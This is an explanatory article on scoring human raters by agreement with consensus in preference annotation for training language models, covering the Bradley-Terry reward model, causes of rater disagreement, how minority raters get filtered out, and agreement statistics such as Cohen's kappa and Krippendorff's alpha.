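# Scoring raters by agreement with consensus in preference annotation for language models

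## Preference data and why raters disagree

Consensus-agreement scoring gives each rater an agreement score, which measures how often their labels match those of other raters, the majority or a fixed reference. Projects use the score to decide which raters to admit, keep or remove, and how much weight to give their labels. In preference annotation, raters judge the answers of language models. Companies that train chatbots collect these judgments in large numbers, and most of the judgments have no answer key, so comparing raters with each other serves as a cheap substitute. Rewarding matching answers is an older idea. In the ESP game, an image-labeling game that von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, both players earned points when their words for a picture matched. According to *Rethinking the ESP Game*, this encouraged players to type obvious words.

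### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these judgments to train language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, which is a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

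The second step uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two model answers, and a rater's judgment of which answer is better and sometimes by how much. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and the training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Raters who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

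Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Two raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater label most of the comparisons, so nobody knew whether a second rater would have chosen differently on those.

Preference training has since become one of several stages. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems such as those in mathematics. He credits the preference stage mainly with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers still use it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers the company engages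 through data platforms, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data in the post-training set. If programs take over the problems with checkable answers, human raters will likely be left with the comparisons on which they disagree most.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn verdicts into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that long predates chatbots. For a prompt *x* and two answers *A* and *B*, the probability that a rater prefers *A* is

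$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here *r* is the reward, a single number for each answer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that answer's chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the raters' verdicts as probable as possible. In practice, they minimize −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)), summed over all pairs.

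The formula includes the prompt and the two answers but not the rater. It therefore gives every rater the same chance of choosing *A* and treats a choice of the lower-scoring answer as a random deviation from a ranking that everyone shares. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of one common truth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of rater effects among the model's four assumptions and adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

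Suppose that eight of ten raters choose *A* over *B*. The best-fitting difference in reward is then ln(8/2), or about 1.39. The pooled labels look alike, and the fitted difference is the same, whether all ten raters lean mildly towards *A* and would each pick it four times in five, or eight always pick *A* and two always pick *B*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues, who found that two-way comparisons alone cannot identify different types of raters and that rankings of three or more answers are needed.

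When raters differ, fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the fitted scores rank answers by how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. The last step of training can then widen the winner's margin. In the idealized optimum they describe, training multiplies the odds of the model writing *A* rather than *B* by *e* raised to β times the difference in reward, where β sets how hard training pushes towards high-scoring answers. For the eight-to-two split, that factor is 4 when β is 1 and 1,024 when β is 5, so at the higher setting users would hardly ever see *B*, though two raters in ten preferred it. Many developers take the majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which removes the two dissenting labels from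 its training data.

None of this does much harm when one answer is clearly better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that raters always have a stable preference to report, but they accept that when raters understand the criterion in the same way and have settled views, disagreement is mostly random error and pooling the labels recovers the signal. Many comparisons plausibly meet those conditions, and the trouble comes from those that don't.

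### Where disagreement comes from

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained each rater's labels for two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They counted a pair as diverging when raters favored different answers, excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some raters found one answer significantly better while others found the other answer significantly better.

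*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement in language data, traces disagreement to the text, the task and the rater. It distinguishes random variation from variation with a pattern that a model could learn. Five sources of disagreement matter most for preference pairs.

**Inattention and spam.** A spammer answers without doing the task, either at random or in a fixed pattern such as always choosing the first answer. A conscientious rater may do much the same at the end of a long shift. Lambert prints two replies to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". One, from a model before post-training, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar. The other gives the name and the dates in office and stops. A rater who prefers the first probably did not read the replies.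 Xu and Jurgens cite research on raters who choose labels to maximize their pay, and a study of four language tasks in which raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time.

Raters can disagree because their instructions are unclear or change during a project. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells the user to practice the slides, sleep and stop overthinking it, while a warm one acknowledges the stress before suggesting a single practice run. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They can each apply their own reading consistently and still disagree. As an example of changing instructions, OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness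 first in the final evaluations. A rater comparing an answer that grants a risky request with one that declines it could follow the instructions both times and prefer a different answer each time.

Raters sometimes disagree because a prompt is ambiguous. One user in HelpSteer2 wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program. In the first answer, the model introduces itself in character as a robust and scalable server. In the second, it prints the command line that a real server would show and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings, and the raters cannot ask the user which was meant. Zhang and colleagues attributed 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2 to underspecified prompts like this one.

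**Raters know different things.** Another HelpSteer2 prompt asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo *n*. One answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. A rater who knows some number theory will mark this answer down, but one who does not may well reward its confident tone. If most raters reward it, the correct verdict will be in the minority.

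**Different values or culture.** A MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, and the other lists some methods. Two raters can understand the prompt and the instructions equally well, know the same facts, and still choose differently because they disagree about how people may treat animals. Xu and Jurgens review research that links judgments of toxic language to raters' political and racial attitudes, and that finds moral values shape judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. Demographic groups are still a poor guide to individuals. On less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographic attributes do not consistently explain who disagrees with whom.

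Differences in taste count as differences in values, and they are far more common than moral conflicts. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and the raters split. Zhang and colleagues found that raters differed over length in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters overlook or forgive, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. These categories overlap because raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons at once.

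Zhang and colleagues conclude from these counts that most disagreements stem from individual preferences rather than rater error. Their evidence only partly supports this. They read the pairs and judged what could have divided the raters, which shows that the raters could have had a good reason to disagree, but not that they disagreed for that reason. Someone clicking at random would also produce mismatches on pairs where one answer is long and the other short.

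Disagreement can also depend on how raters are asked to judge a pair. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of answers twice, once by scoring each answer separately and once by choosing between the two. They assigned two students to each pair and deliberately left "quality" undefined. Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, but how far two students differed on a pair in one format correlated only weakly (0.2) with how far they differed on it in the other. With so few raters per pair, some of that instability must be due to chance. The result is still evidence against the idea that careful raters will disagree on the same pairs however the question is asked.

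### What an agreement score leaves out

A dissenting rater in any of the five cases loses the same amount of agreement score, because the score counts matches and mismatches with the majority label but not the reasons for them. The cases nevertheless call for different responses. A project manager would want to dismiss the spammer, rewrite the guideline that left "helpful" open to interpretation, and have the prompt about the database clarified. The number theorist should get more of the mathematical work, and there may be nothing to correct in the case of the rater with the unpopular view on disciplining pets.

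A project's average agreement rate also doesn't show whether raters disagree because of errors or because their opinions differ. The 73% agreement among the InstructGPT raters could arise if they all shared one ranking but each made random errors on about 16% of pairs. It could also arise if they made no errors but were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 55%. Collecting more labels per pair would average out the errors in the first case, but in the second the raters would remain evenly divided on the same pairs.

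In real projects, raters disagree partly because of carelessness and error and partly because they hold different but legitimate views. Anyone who hires and dismisses raters by agreement assumes that most of the disagreement in their project is of the first kind. How safe that assumption is depends partly on what the judgments are for. A company that wants one written policy applied uniformly has more reason to value agreement than a company surveying its users. The questions are whether scoring raters by consensus mainly removes carelessness and error or also suppresses legitimate minority, expert and culturally specific judgments, and whether other methods can catch careless raters without discarding dissenting ones.

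## How a rater's agreement score is computed

An agreement score is usually the percentage of a rater's labels that match a reference, and the reference varies by project. The *Members dashboard* in Label Studio, HumanSignal's annotation program, lists a rater's average agreement with other raters, with fixed "ground truth" answers and with a model's predictions, along with the share of the rater's labels that reviewers accepted. The same rater can do well on one of these measures and badly on another because each takes the correct label from a different source.

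### What the rater is compared with

**Gold questions.** A project's designers answer some items and hide them among the ordinary ones. A rater's score is the share of these items on which the rater gave the designers' answer. *Test Question Best Practices*, from the data-labeling company Appen, recommends 50 to 100 gold questions per job. Raters answer some in a quiz before they start and others as they work. According to Appen's *Quality Management*, the program checks each answer against the job owner's, so the owner decides what counts as correct. Owners can accept several answers to a subjective question, such as whether a tweet is slightly or highly positive. This helps less with preference pairs, because a rater can't fail a gold question by choosing *A* or *B* if both are accepted.

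Writing gold questions takes time, and some projects use the raters' majority answer instead. *How to check Tolokers*, from the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, explains that if three of five raters choose the same answer, "we assume it is correct". Toloka's rule scores each rater by the percentage of their answers that match the majority.

A rater's agreement score depends on whether their own vote counts towards the majority. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, counted it. In a worked example in Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*, two workers answer "coat" and a third answers "sweater", so "coat" becomes the agreed answer and only the third worker loses points. In a group this small, each rater's vote has a large influence on the answer they are scored against. If three raters chose between two options by flipping coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time.

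Vendors disagree about whether to use this method for matters of taste. Toloka's *Majority vote* advises against it for tasks without a correct answer, such as "Which image do you like best?" HumanSignal, in *Manage Quality at Scale with Super-granular Agreement*, calls consensus agreement the only practical way to manage taste and quality when people evaluate AI agents. Preference pairs often resemble the tasks Toloka excludes, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists agreement among the usual checks on preference raters.

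**Every other rater in turn.** Mean pairwise agreement needs no vote. For rater *i*, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|K_i|}\sum_{k \in K_i}\frac{1}{n_k-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbf{1}[y_{ik}=y_{jk}]$$

Here *K<sub>i</sub>* is the set of items that rater *i* and at least one other rater labeled, *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of raters who labeled item *k*, and *y<sub>ik</sub>* is rater *i*'s label for it. The last term is 1 if raters *i* and *j* gave the same label and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out rater *i*'s own label because it always matches itself. With two raters per item, counting it would turn a score of 0% into 50%.

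Kaplan's *In the Loop* gives an example in which four raters choose the best of three answers. Two pick *A*, one picks *B* and one picks *C*. Only one of the six possible pairs of raters matches, so average agreement is about 17%. Each rater who picked *A* matches one of the three others and scores 33%, while the other two raters score 0%. Kaplan describes raters who consistently agree with others as strong and suggests that weak ones may need more training. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tests a common variant that averages a rater's Cohen's kappa with each of the other raters. Cohen's kappa corrects for matches expected by chance. In every version, the other raters' answers together define what is correct, and each of those raters counts equally.

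In Label Studio, reviewers can accept a label, reject it, or fix and accept it. HumanSignal's *Project settings* defines the acceptance score as the number of accepted labels, including fixed ones, divided by the number of reviewed labels. The reviewer decides what counts as correct, but sees the rater's choice first and may accept one they would not have made themselves.

In a stricter check, an expert independently labels the same pairs. The company then calculates the share of the rater's labels that match the expert's and compares it with a threshold. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proves that this is the best possible test that uses only the matches. It also finds that differences in raters' preferences make monitoring intrinsically difficult.

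Written rules can replace part of the reviewer's work. In the Chinese-language preference project described in *Cheems* (2025), two raters label each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement. They discuss any differences and try to settle them by the project's guidelines rather than by personal judgment. Significant disagreements that they can't resolve go to the project's data teams and finally to the algorithm developers. For a two-way choice, 90% agreement is demanding because two raters with the same view would each have to label according to it about 95% of the time.

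When the reference is a model, the score is the share of the rater's labels that match the model's predictions. The people who labeled the model's training data therefore indirectly determine which labels count as correct. If the model was trained on majority labels, the score measures agreement with an earlier majority.

### Ten equally careful raters

Suppose that ten raters label the same large set of preference pairs, choosing *A* or *B* for each. All ten hold the same view on 70% of the pairs. On the other 30%, the contested pairs, eight raters hold one view and two hold the other. Each rater independently gives the label that fits their own view 90% of the time and gives the opposite label by mistake 10% of the time.

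In this example, each rater follows their own view on 90% of items and chooses against it by mistake on the other 10%, independently of other raters. Two raters with the same view agree when both follow it or both make a mistake, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Two raters with opposite views agree only when exactly one makes a mistake, which is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of items.

Each majority rater has nine colleagues, of whom seven share their view of the contested items and two don't. Mean pairwise agreement is therefore

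- (7 × 0.82 + 2 × 0.18) / 9 = 68% on contested items, and
- 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 78% overall.

Each minority rater has one colleague who shares their view and eight who don't, which gives

- (1 × 0.82 + 8 × 0.18) / 9 = 25% on contested items, and
- 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 65% overall.

To score 65%, a majority rater would have to be careless enough to follow their own view only about 72% of the time. A project that removes everyone below 70% would lose both minority raters. If one majority rater followed their own view only 80% of the time, that rater would score 71% and stay, despite making twice as many mistakes as either rater removed.

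Comparing each rater with the majority vote of the other nine widens the gap between the scores of majority and minority raters. Individual raters' mistakes mostly cancel out in the vote, so its result is nearly always the majority view. A rater who holds that view then scores 89%, while a rater who holds the minority view scores 66%.

With gold questions, raters' scores depend on which items the designers choose and whose view the designers share. If the designers use only uncontested items, all ten raters score 90%. If they include contested items in the same proportion as the rest of the data and share the majority's view, the minority raters score 66%. If they share the minority's view instead, the eight majority raters score 66%, and a 70% cutoff removes all of them.

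These are long-run averages, and scores based on a few items vary widely around them. One of Toloka's sample rules bans a rater who has given at least three answers and matched the majority on fewer than 65% of them, so two mismatches in the first three answers are enough for a ban. With the majority-match scores above, about 3% of majority raters and 27% of minority raters would be banned this way.

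Real raters may also be less consistent than the example assumes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They were more consistent when their first preference had been strong (74%) than when it had been slight (59%). If their views were stable and their errors independent, the 68% figure implies that they followed their own views about 80% of the time. At that rate, the majority raters in the example would score 66% and the minority raters 58%, so a 70% cutoff would remove everyone.

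### Larger minorities and more contested items

The gap between the two groups' mean pairwise agreement follows a short formula. With *n* raters, of whom *m* hold the minority view on a share *c* of the items, and with everyone following their own view with probability *p*, it is

$$\text{gap} = c\,(2p-1)^2\,\frac{n-2m}{n-1}$$

The gap is proportional to the share of contested items and disappears when the two groups are equal in size. It also grows with *p*. Better instructions or more careful raters would increase the minority's disadvantage, because fewer random slips would hide the difference of opinion.

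The table gives the majority raters' score first and the minority raters' score second, for ten raters who follow their own view 90% of the time.

| Minority raters | 10% of items contested | 30% contested | 50% contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 81% / 76% | 80% / 63% | 78% / 50% |
| 2 of 10 | 81% / 76% | 78% / 65% | 75% / 54% |
| 3 of 10 | 80% / 77% | 76% / 67% | 71% / 57% |
| 4 of 10 | 79% / 78% | 73% / 69% | 68% / 61% |

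When only 10% of items are contested, a 70% cutoff excludes no one, so agreement scoring does little harm to raters in the minority. If two of ten raters are in the minority, they begin to fall below the cutoff once about 21% of items are contested. A rater who is alone in disagreeing on half the items scores 50%, the same as someone who flips a coin.

In the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, raters diverged on 24% and 39% of pairs. Those figures include random mistakes, so the share of contested pairs could be much lower in both.

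### What happens after a removal

Removing raters changes the scores of those who stay. Suppose the project removes only its lowest scorer, one of the two minority raters, and recalculates. The other minority rater, now the only one with that view, falls from 65% to 63%, while the majority raters rise from 78% to 80%. When the second minority rater is also removed, the remaining eight all score 82%. The project's average has risen from 75% to 82%, although nobody has become more careful. The majority rater who follows their own view only 80% of the time also rises, from 71% to 74%.

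One rater's departure can push others below the cutoff. With four minority raters, 30% of items contested and a cutoff of 69%, all four pass at 69.2%. If one of them leaves for any reason, the other three drop to 67.6% and fail.

Some systems can recalculate agreement without the work of low-scoring raters. Amazon let Mechanical Turk customers automatically reject work when a worker's agreement score fell below a cutoff, and exclude the rejected work from the agreement calculation. According to Appen's *Guide To Test Question Settings*, a rater who falls below the minimum accuracy on gold questions is removed from the job, and all of their answers are disregarded. Any majority computed afterwards therefore also excludes their votes on ordinary items.

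Projects can also keep a rater but reduce their influence. *Trust Score & Worker Levels*, a labeling service's guide for its workers, describes a trust score based on how often a worker matches the final consensus. The score affects which tasks workers get and how much their labels count in later votes. If votes in the ten-rater example counted in proportion to each rater's match with the majority, the minority's share of the vote would fall from 20% to about 16%. CrowdTruth, one of the methods that Fleisig and colleagues test, applies similar feedback within a single calculation, giving more weight to agreement with high-scoring raters and recalculating until the scores settle. It also gives less weight to ambiguous items, which reduces the penalty for dissent where raters are evenly split, though an item that splits eight to two would still count as fairly clear.

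*Minority Reports* (Liao et al., 2025) describes a system, developed with an annotation company, that predicts before a rater answers whether they are likely to contradict the combined label. It gives likely dissenters other work instead, which keeps their dissenting labels out of the data. This saves the cost of redundant labels but risks changing the combined result.

### Guessing what others will answer

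Raters who know how they are scored have a reason to change their answers. Output agreement, a close relative of agreement scoring, pays people when their answer matches another person's. It is meant to reward effort where nobody can check the answers, and Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, work out how large the payment should be when effort is harder for some workers than for others. The incentive works against spammers because, in the ten-rater example, someone clicking at random matches other raters only half the time.

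Whether agreement scoring also rewards honesty depends on what raters believe about each other. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that the expected reward for an answer equals the probability, given what the rater has seen, that a peer will give the same one. A rater who judges *A* better and expects 70% of peers to agree does best by answering *A*. But in the ten-rater example, a minority rater's own answer on a contested item would match a randomly chosen peer's 19% of the time, and the other answer would match 81% of the time. Switching to the majority's answer on contested items, with the same 10% rate of slips, would raise this rater's overall score from 65% to 80%.

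Knowledge that few others share creates the same problem. In an example from *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a person labeling a photograph recognizes an Iberian lynx but expects others to see only a lynx. Writing "lynx" earns a higher reward, much as obvious words did in the ESP game. The paper calls such schemes disguised guessing games, except that people who wrongly assume most others share their view will still answer honestly.

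Feedback from the project can correct that assumption. Appen shows raters the reasons for the expected answer when they miss a gold question. *Trust Score & Worker Levels* advises workers whose score has dropped to look for patterns in the tasks on which they disagree, and to skip tasks they aren't confident about. This is sensible advice for a careless worker, but a minority rater who followed it could learn which items are contested and skip them, which would raise their score to 82% and leave those items to the majority.

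Raters can also match each other without judging the answers. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) points out that if everyone gives the same report on every task, everyone earns the maximum payment. Raters can come close to this without conspiring. Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data* warns that raters who all favor long, confident and neatly formatted answers will agree with each other whether or not those answers are good.

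## Agreement statistics and what they can show

An agreement score describes one rater, while an inter-rater agreement statistic measures how much a group of raters agrees, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers publish these statistics as evidence that a dataset is sound. There are several such statistics because projects differ in the number of raters, the kind of label and the number of missing labels.

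### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between projects. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) notes that two people who label at random agree half the time when there are two labels and a third of the time when there are three. Chance agreement also rises when one label dominates. If there are two labels and both raters give the same one to 95% of items without looking at them, they will agree on about 90.5%.

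Cohen's kappa corrects for both effects. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is raw agreement, *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, and *p*<sub>1*c*</sub> and *p*<sub>2*c*</sub> are the shares of items that the first and second raters label *c*. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

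Two sets of 100 preference pairs with the same raw agreement can have very different kappas:

| | Both choose *A* | Only rater 1 chooses *A* | Only rater 2 chooses *A* | Both choose *B* | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Lopsided labels | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Both rows could describe the same judgments. Suppose two raters compare a new model with an old one, both prefer the new model on 90 prompts, and they disagree on the other ten. If *A* always stands for the new model, the counts are 90/5/5/0, which give a kappa of −0.05. If the interface shuffles the answers and *A* stands for whichever comes first, the counts will average 45/5/5/45, which give a kappa of 0.80. Both values are correct, but the 0.80 reflects how often the raters pick the same answer, while the −0.05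 reflects that they never both prefer the old model. Readers need to know what the labels stood for before they can interpret a kappa.

With balanced labels and a two-way choice, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one. Raw agreement of 63% therefore gives a kappa of 0.26.

### More raters, graded answers and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa is for projects in which a fixed number of raters, not necessarily the same people, label each item:

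$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad \bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_c \frac{n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_c^2$$

*N* is the number of items, *n* the number of raters per item, *n<sub>ic</sub>* the number who give item *i* the label *c*, and *p<sub>c</sub>* the share of all labels that are *c*. When three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item contributes one third to the average. In the ten-rater example, two raters drawn at random agree on 75% of items, and with balanced labels Fleiss' kappa is 0.50.

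Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, while Fleiss' kappa estimates it from all raters' labels pooled. Artstein and Poesio illustrate the difference with two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. They agree less often than two like-minded analysts would, so their advice is less reproducible, but a client has more reason to trust them when they do agree. Cohen's kappa therefore gives their agreement a higher score than Fleiss' does. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling for judging whether another group of raters would reproduce a dataset, though they find that the two versions seldom differ much in practice.

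Raters often say how much better an answer is. Quadratic-weighted kappa is for two raters who use an ordered scale like this, and it penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

*O<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of items that the first rater puts in category *i* and the second in category *j*, *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the share expected by chance, and *k* is the number of categories. On a five-step scale, a one-step disagreement has a sixteenth of the weight of a disagreement between the two ends.

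Weighting disagreements by their size can change kappa a great deal. In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) reanalyzed the work of two neurologists who had sorted 149 patients in Winnipeg into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for only 43% of patients, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.21. But about three-quarters of their disagreements were one class apart, and the quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.52. In preference data, this leniency toward small disagreements can hide cases where raters disagree about which response is better. On a four-point scale with no option for a tie, "*A* is slightly better" and "*B* is slightly better" are one step apart, so weighted kappa penalizes that disagreement no more than one between "slightly better" and "much better" for the same response.

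Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing labels:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the average distance between labels that different raters gave the same item, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole dataset regardless of item. Researchers choose how to measure distance. For a choice between *A* and *B*, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. Alpha suits crowdsourced preference data because each person typically labels only a small part of the set. With *A* or *B* labels and plenty of data, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

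### Where the cutoffs come from

Landis and Koch also published the best-known scale for interpreting kappa. The right-hand column below gives the equivalent raw agreement for a balanced two-way choice.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label | Raw agreement, balanced two-way choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Below 50% |
| 0–0.20 | Slight | 50–60% |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 60–70% |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 70–80% |
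| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 80–90% |
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect | 90–100% |

Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the neurologists' diagnoses. Even for those diagnoses, the label depends on the statistic used. Agreement on the Winnipeg diagnoses is "fair" without weights and "moderate" with quadratic weights.

The stricter cutoffs of 0.667 and 0.80 come from content analysis, in which researchers code texts such as newspaper articles and draw conclusions from the codes. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, defines reliability as the ability to rely on data, and warns that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely. Artstein and Poesio trace the cutoffs to his 1980 textbook, where values above 0.80 counted as good and those between 0.67 and 0.80 allowed tentative conclusions. Jean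 Carletta brought this convention into language research in 1996. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff proposed the lower boundary very cautiously, and he later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard".

An alpha of 0.65 is thus "substantial" on one scale and too low for tentative conclusions on the other. Artstein and Poesio write that deciding what level of agreement is adequate for a given purpose is "little more than a black art". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* nevertheless tells developers that values above 0.6 are generally acceptable. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of how language models diagnose students' errors in math tutoring, more cautiously sets a benchmark of 0.70 in advance and states that this is not a universal threshold.

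### Typical values for preference data

Preference data usually fall below all of these cutoffs. Anthropic's 2022 paper on its helpfulness and harmlessness data reported 63% agreement with its raters, or a kappa of about 0.26. The published data have only one label per pair, so outsiders could not calculate how often raters agreed with each other. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people relabel 1,000 of the helpfulness pairs, with three people labeling each pair. Alpha was 0.25, and the new labels matched the original ones 59% of the time.

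Only native English speakers with an approval rating of at least 95% could take part, so a lack of screening does not explain that result. The interface may have contributed, because it blurred all the text except the words under the mouse cursor, which is an awkward way to read. Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 against 315 milliseconds per word) and more often went back and forth between the two answers, which looks more like indecision than careless clicking.

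Other projects report higher figures. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), two raters of the same pair agreed on 72.1% of choices, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters converts to a kappa of about 0.46. Both kappas fall within the range of 0.3 to 0.5 that *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) gives as typical of preference evaluations and user satisfaction tests.

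### One cutoff for every task

Wong and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold such as 0.6 is unreasonable for subjective tasks labeled by people with varied cultures and training. For preference pairs, it may be impossible for any group to reach that threshold. The ten people who repeated their comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice only 68% of the time. If raters' errors are independent, raters cannot on average agree with each other more than they agree with themselves, so a group as inconsistent as those ten could reach a kappa of at most about 0.36, even if all its members held the same views.

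Rare labels also lower alpha and kappa. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports raw agreement above 85% but alpha below 0.45 for four studies in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, raters judged answers to be complete only 11.8% of the time, and kappa was 0.41. Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each label is, was 0.85 for the same judgments.

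A low kappa of this kind can reflect a real problem with the labels. In *BAIT* (2026), two people searched 50 news articles for passages that could trigger cognitive biases. They agreed on whether the "bandwagon effect" was present for 45 of the articles, but kappa was only 0.23. One person marked the effect in three articles and the other in four, and since they disagreed on five, they marked only one article in common. Anyone looking for bandwagon appeals would be right to distrust those labels.

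Agreement can also vary widely when different people follow the same instructions. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments with an unstated part. Alpha ranged from 0.22 in one batch to 0.75 in another, mainly because of differences between the raters rather than the texts. With a cutoff of 0.667, the project would have passed or failed depending on who was assigned to the batch.

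*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics for language data, likewise notes that the usual thresholds are not universally accepted. It reviews research finding that many dataset papers report kappa without considering label balance, sample size or rater expertise. A reader needs at least the label balance and the raw agreement to tell whether a low kappa comes from a rare label or from confused raters.

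### Reliable labels can still mislead

Labels are reliable if other raters following the same procedure would produce similar ones, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient, since two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the use of preference labels: people have a preference between the two answers, the task captures it, and combining the labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. High agreement does not establish the first two assumptions, since raters with no real preference can still agree by all favoring longer answers.

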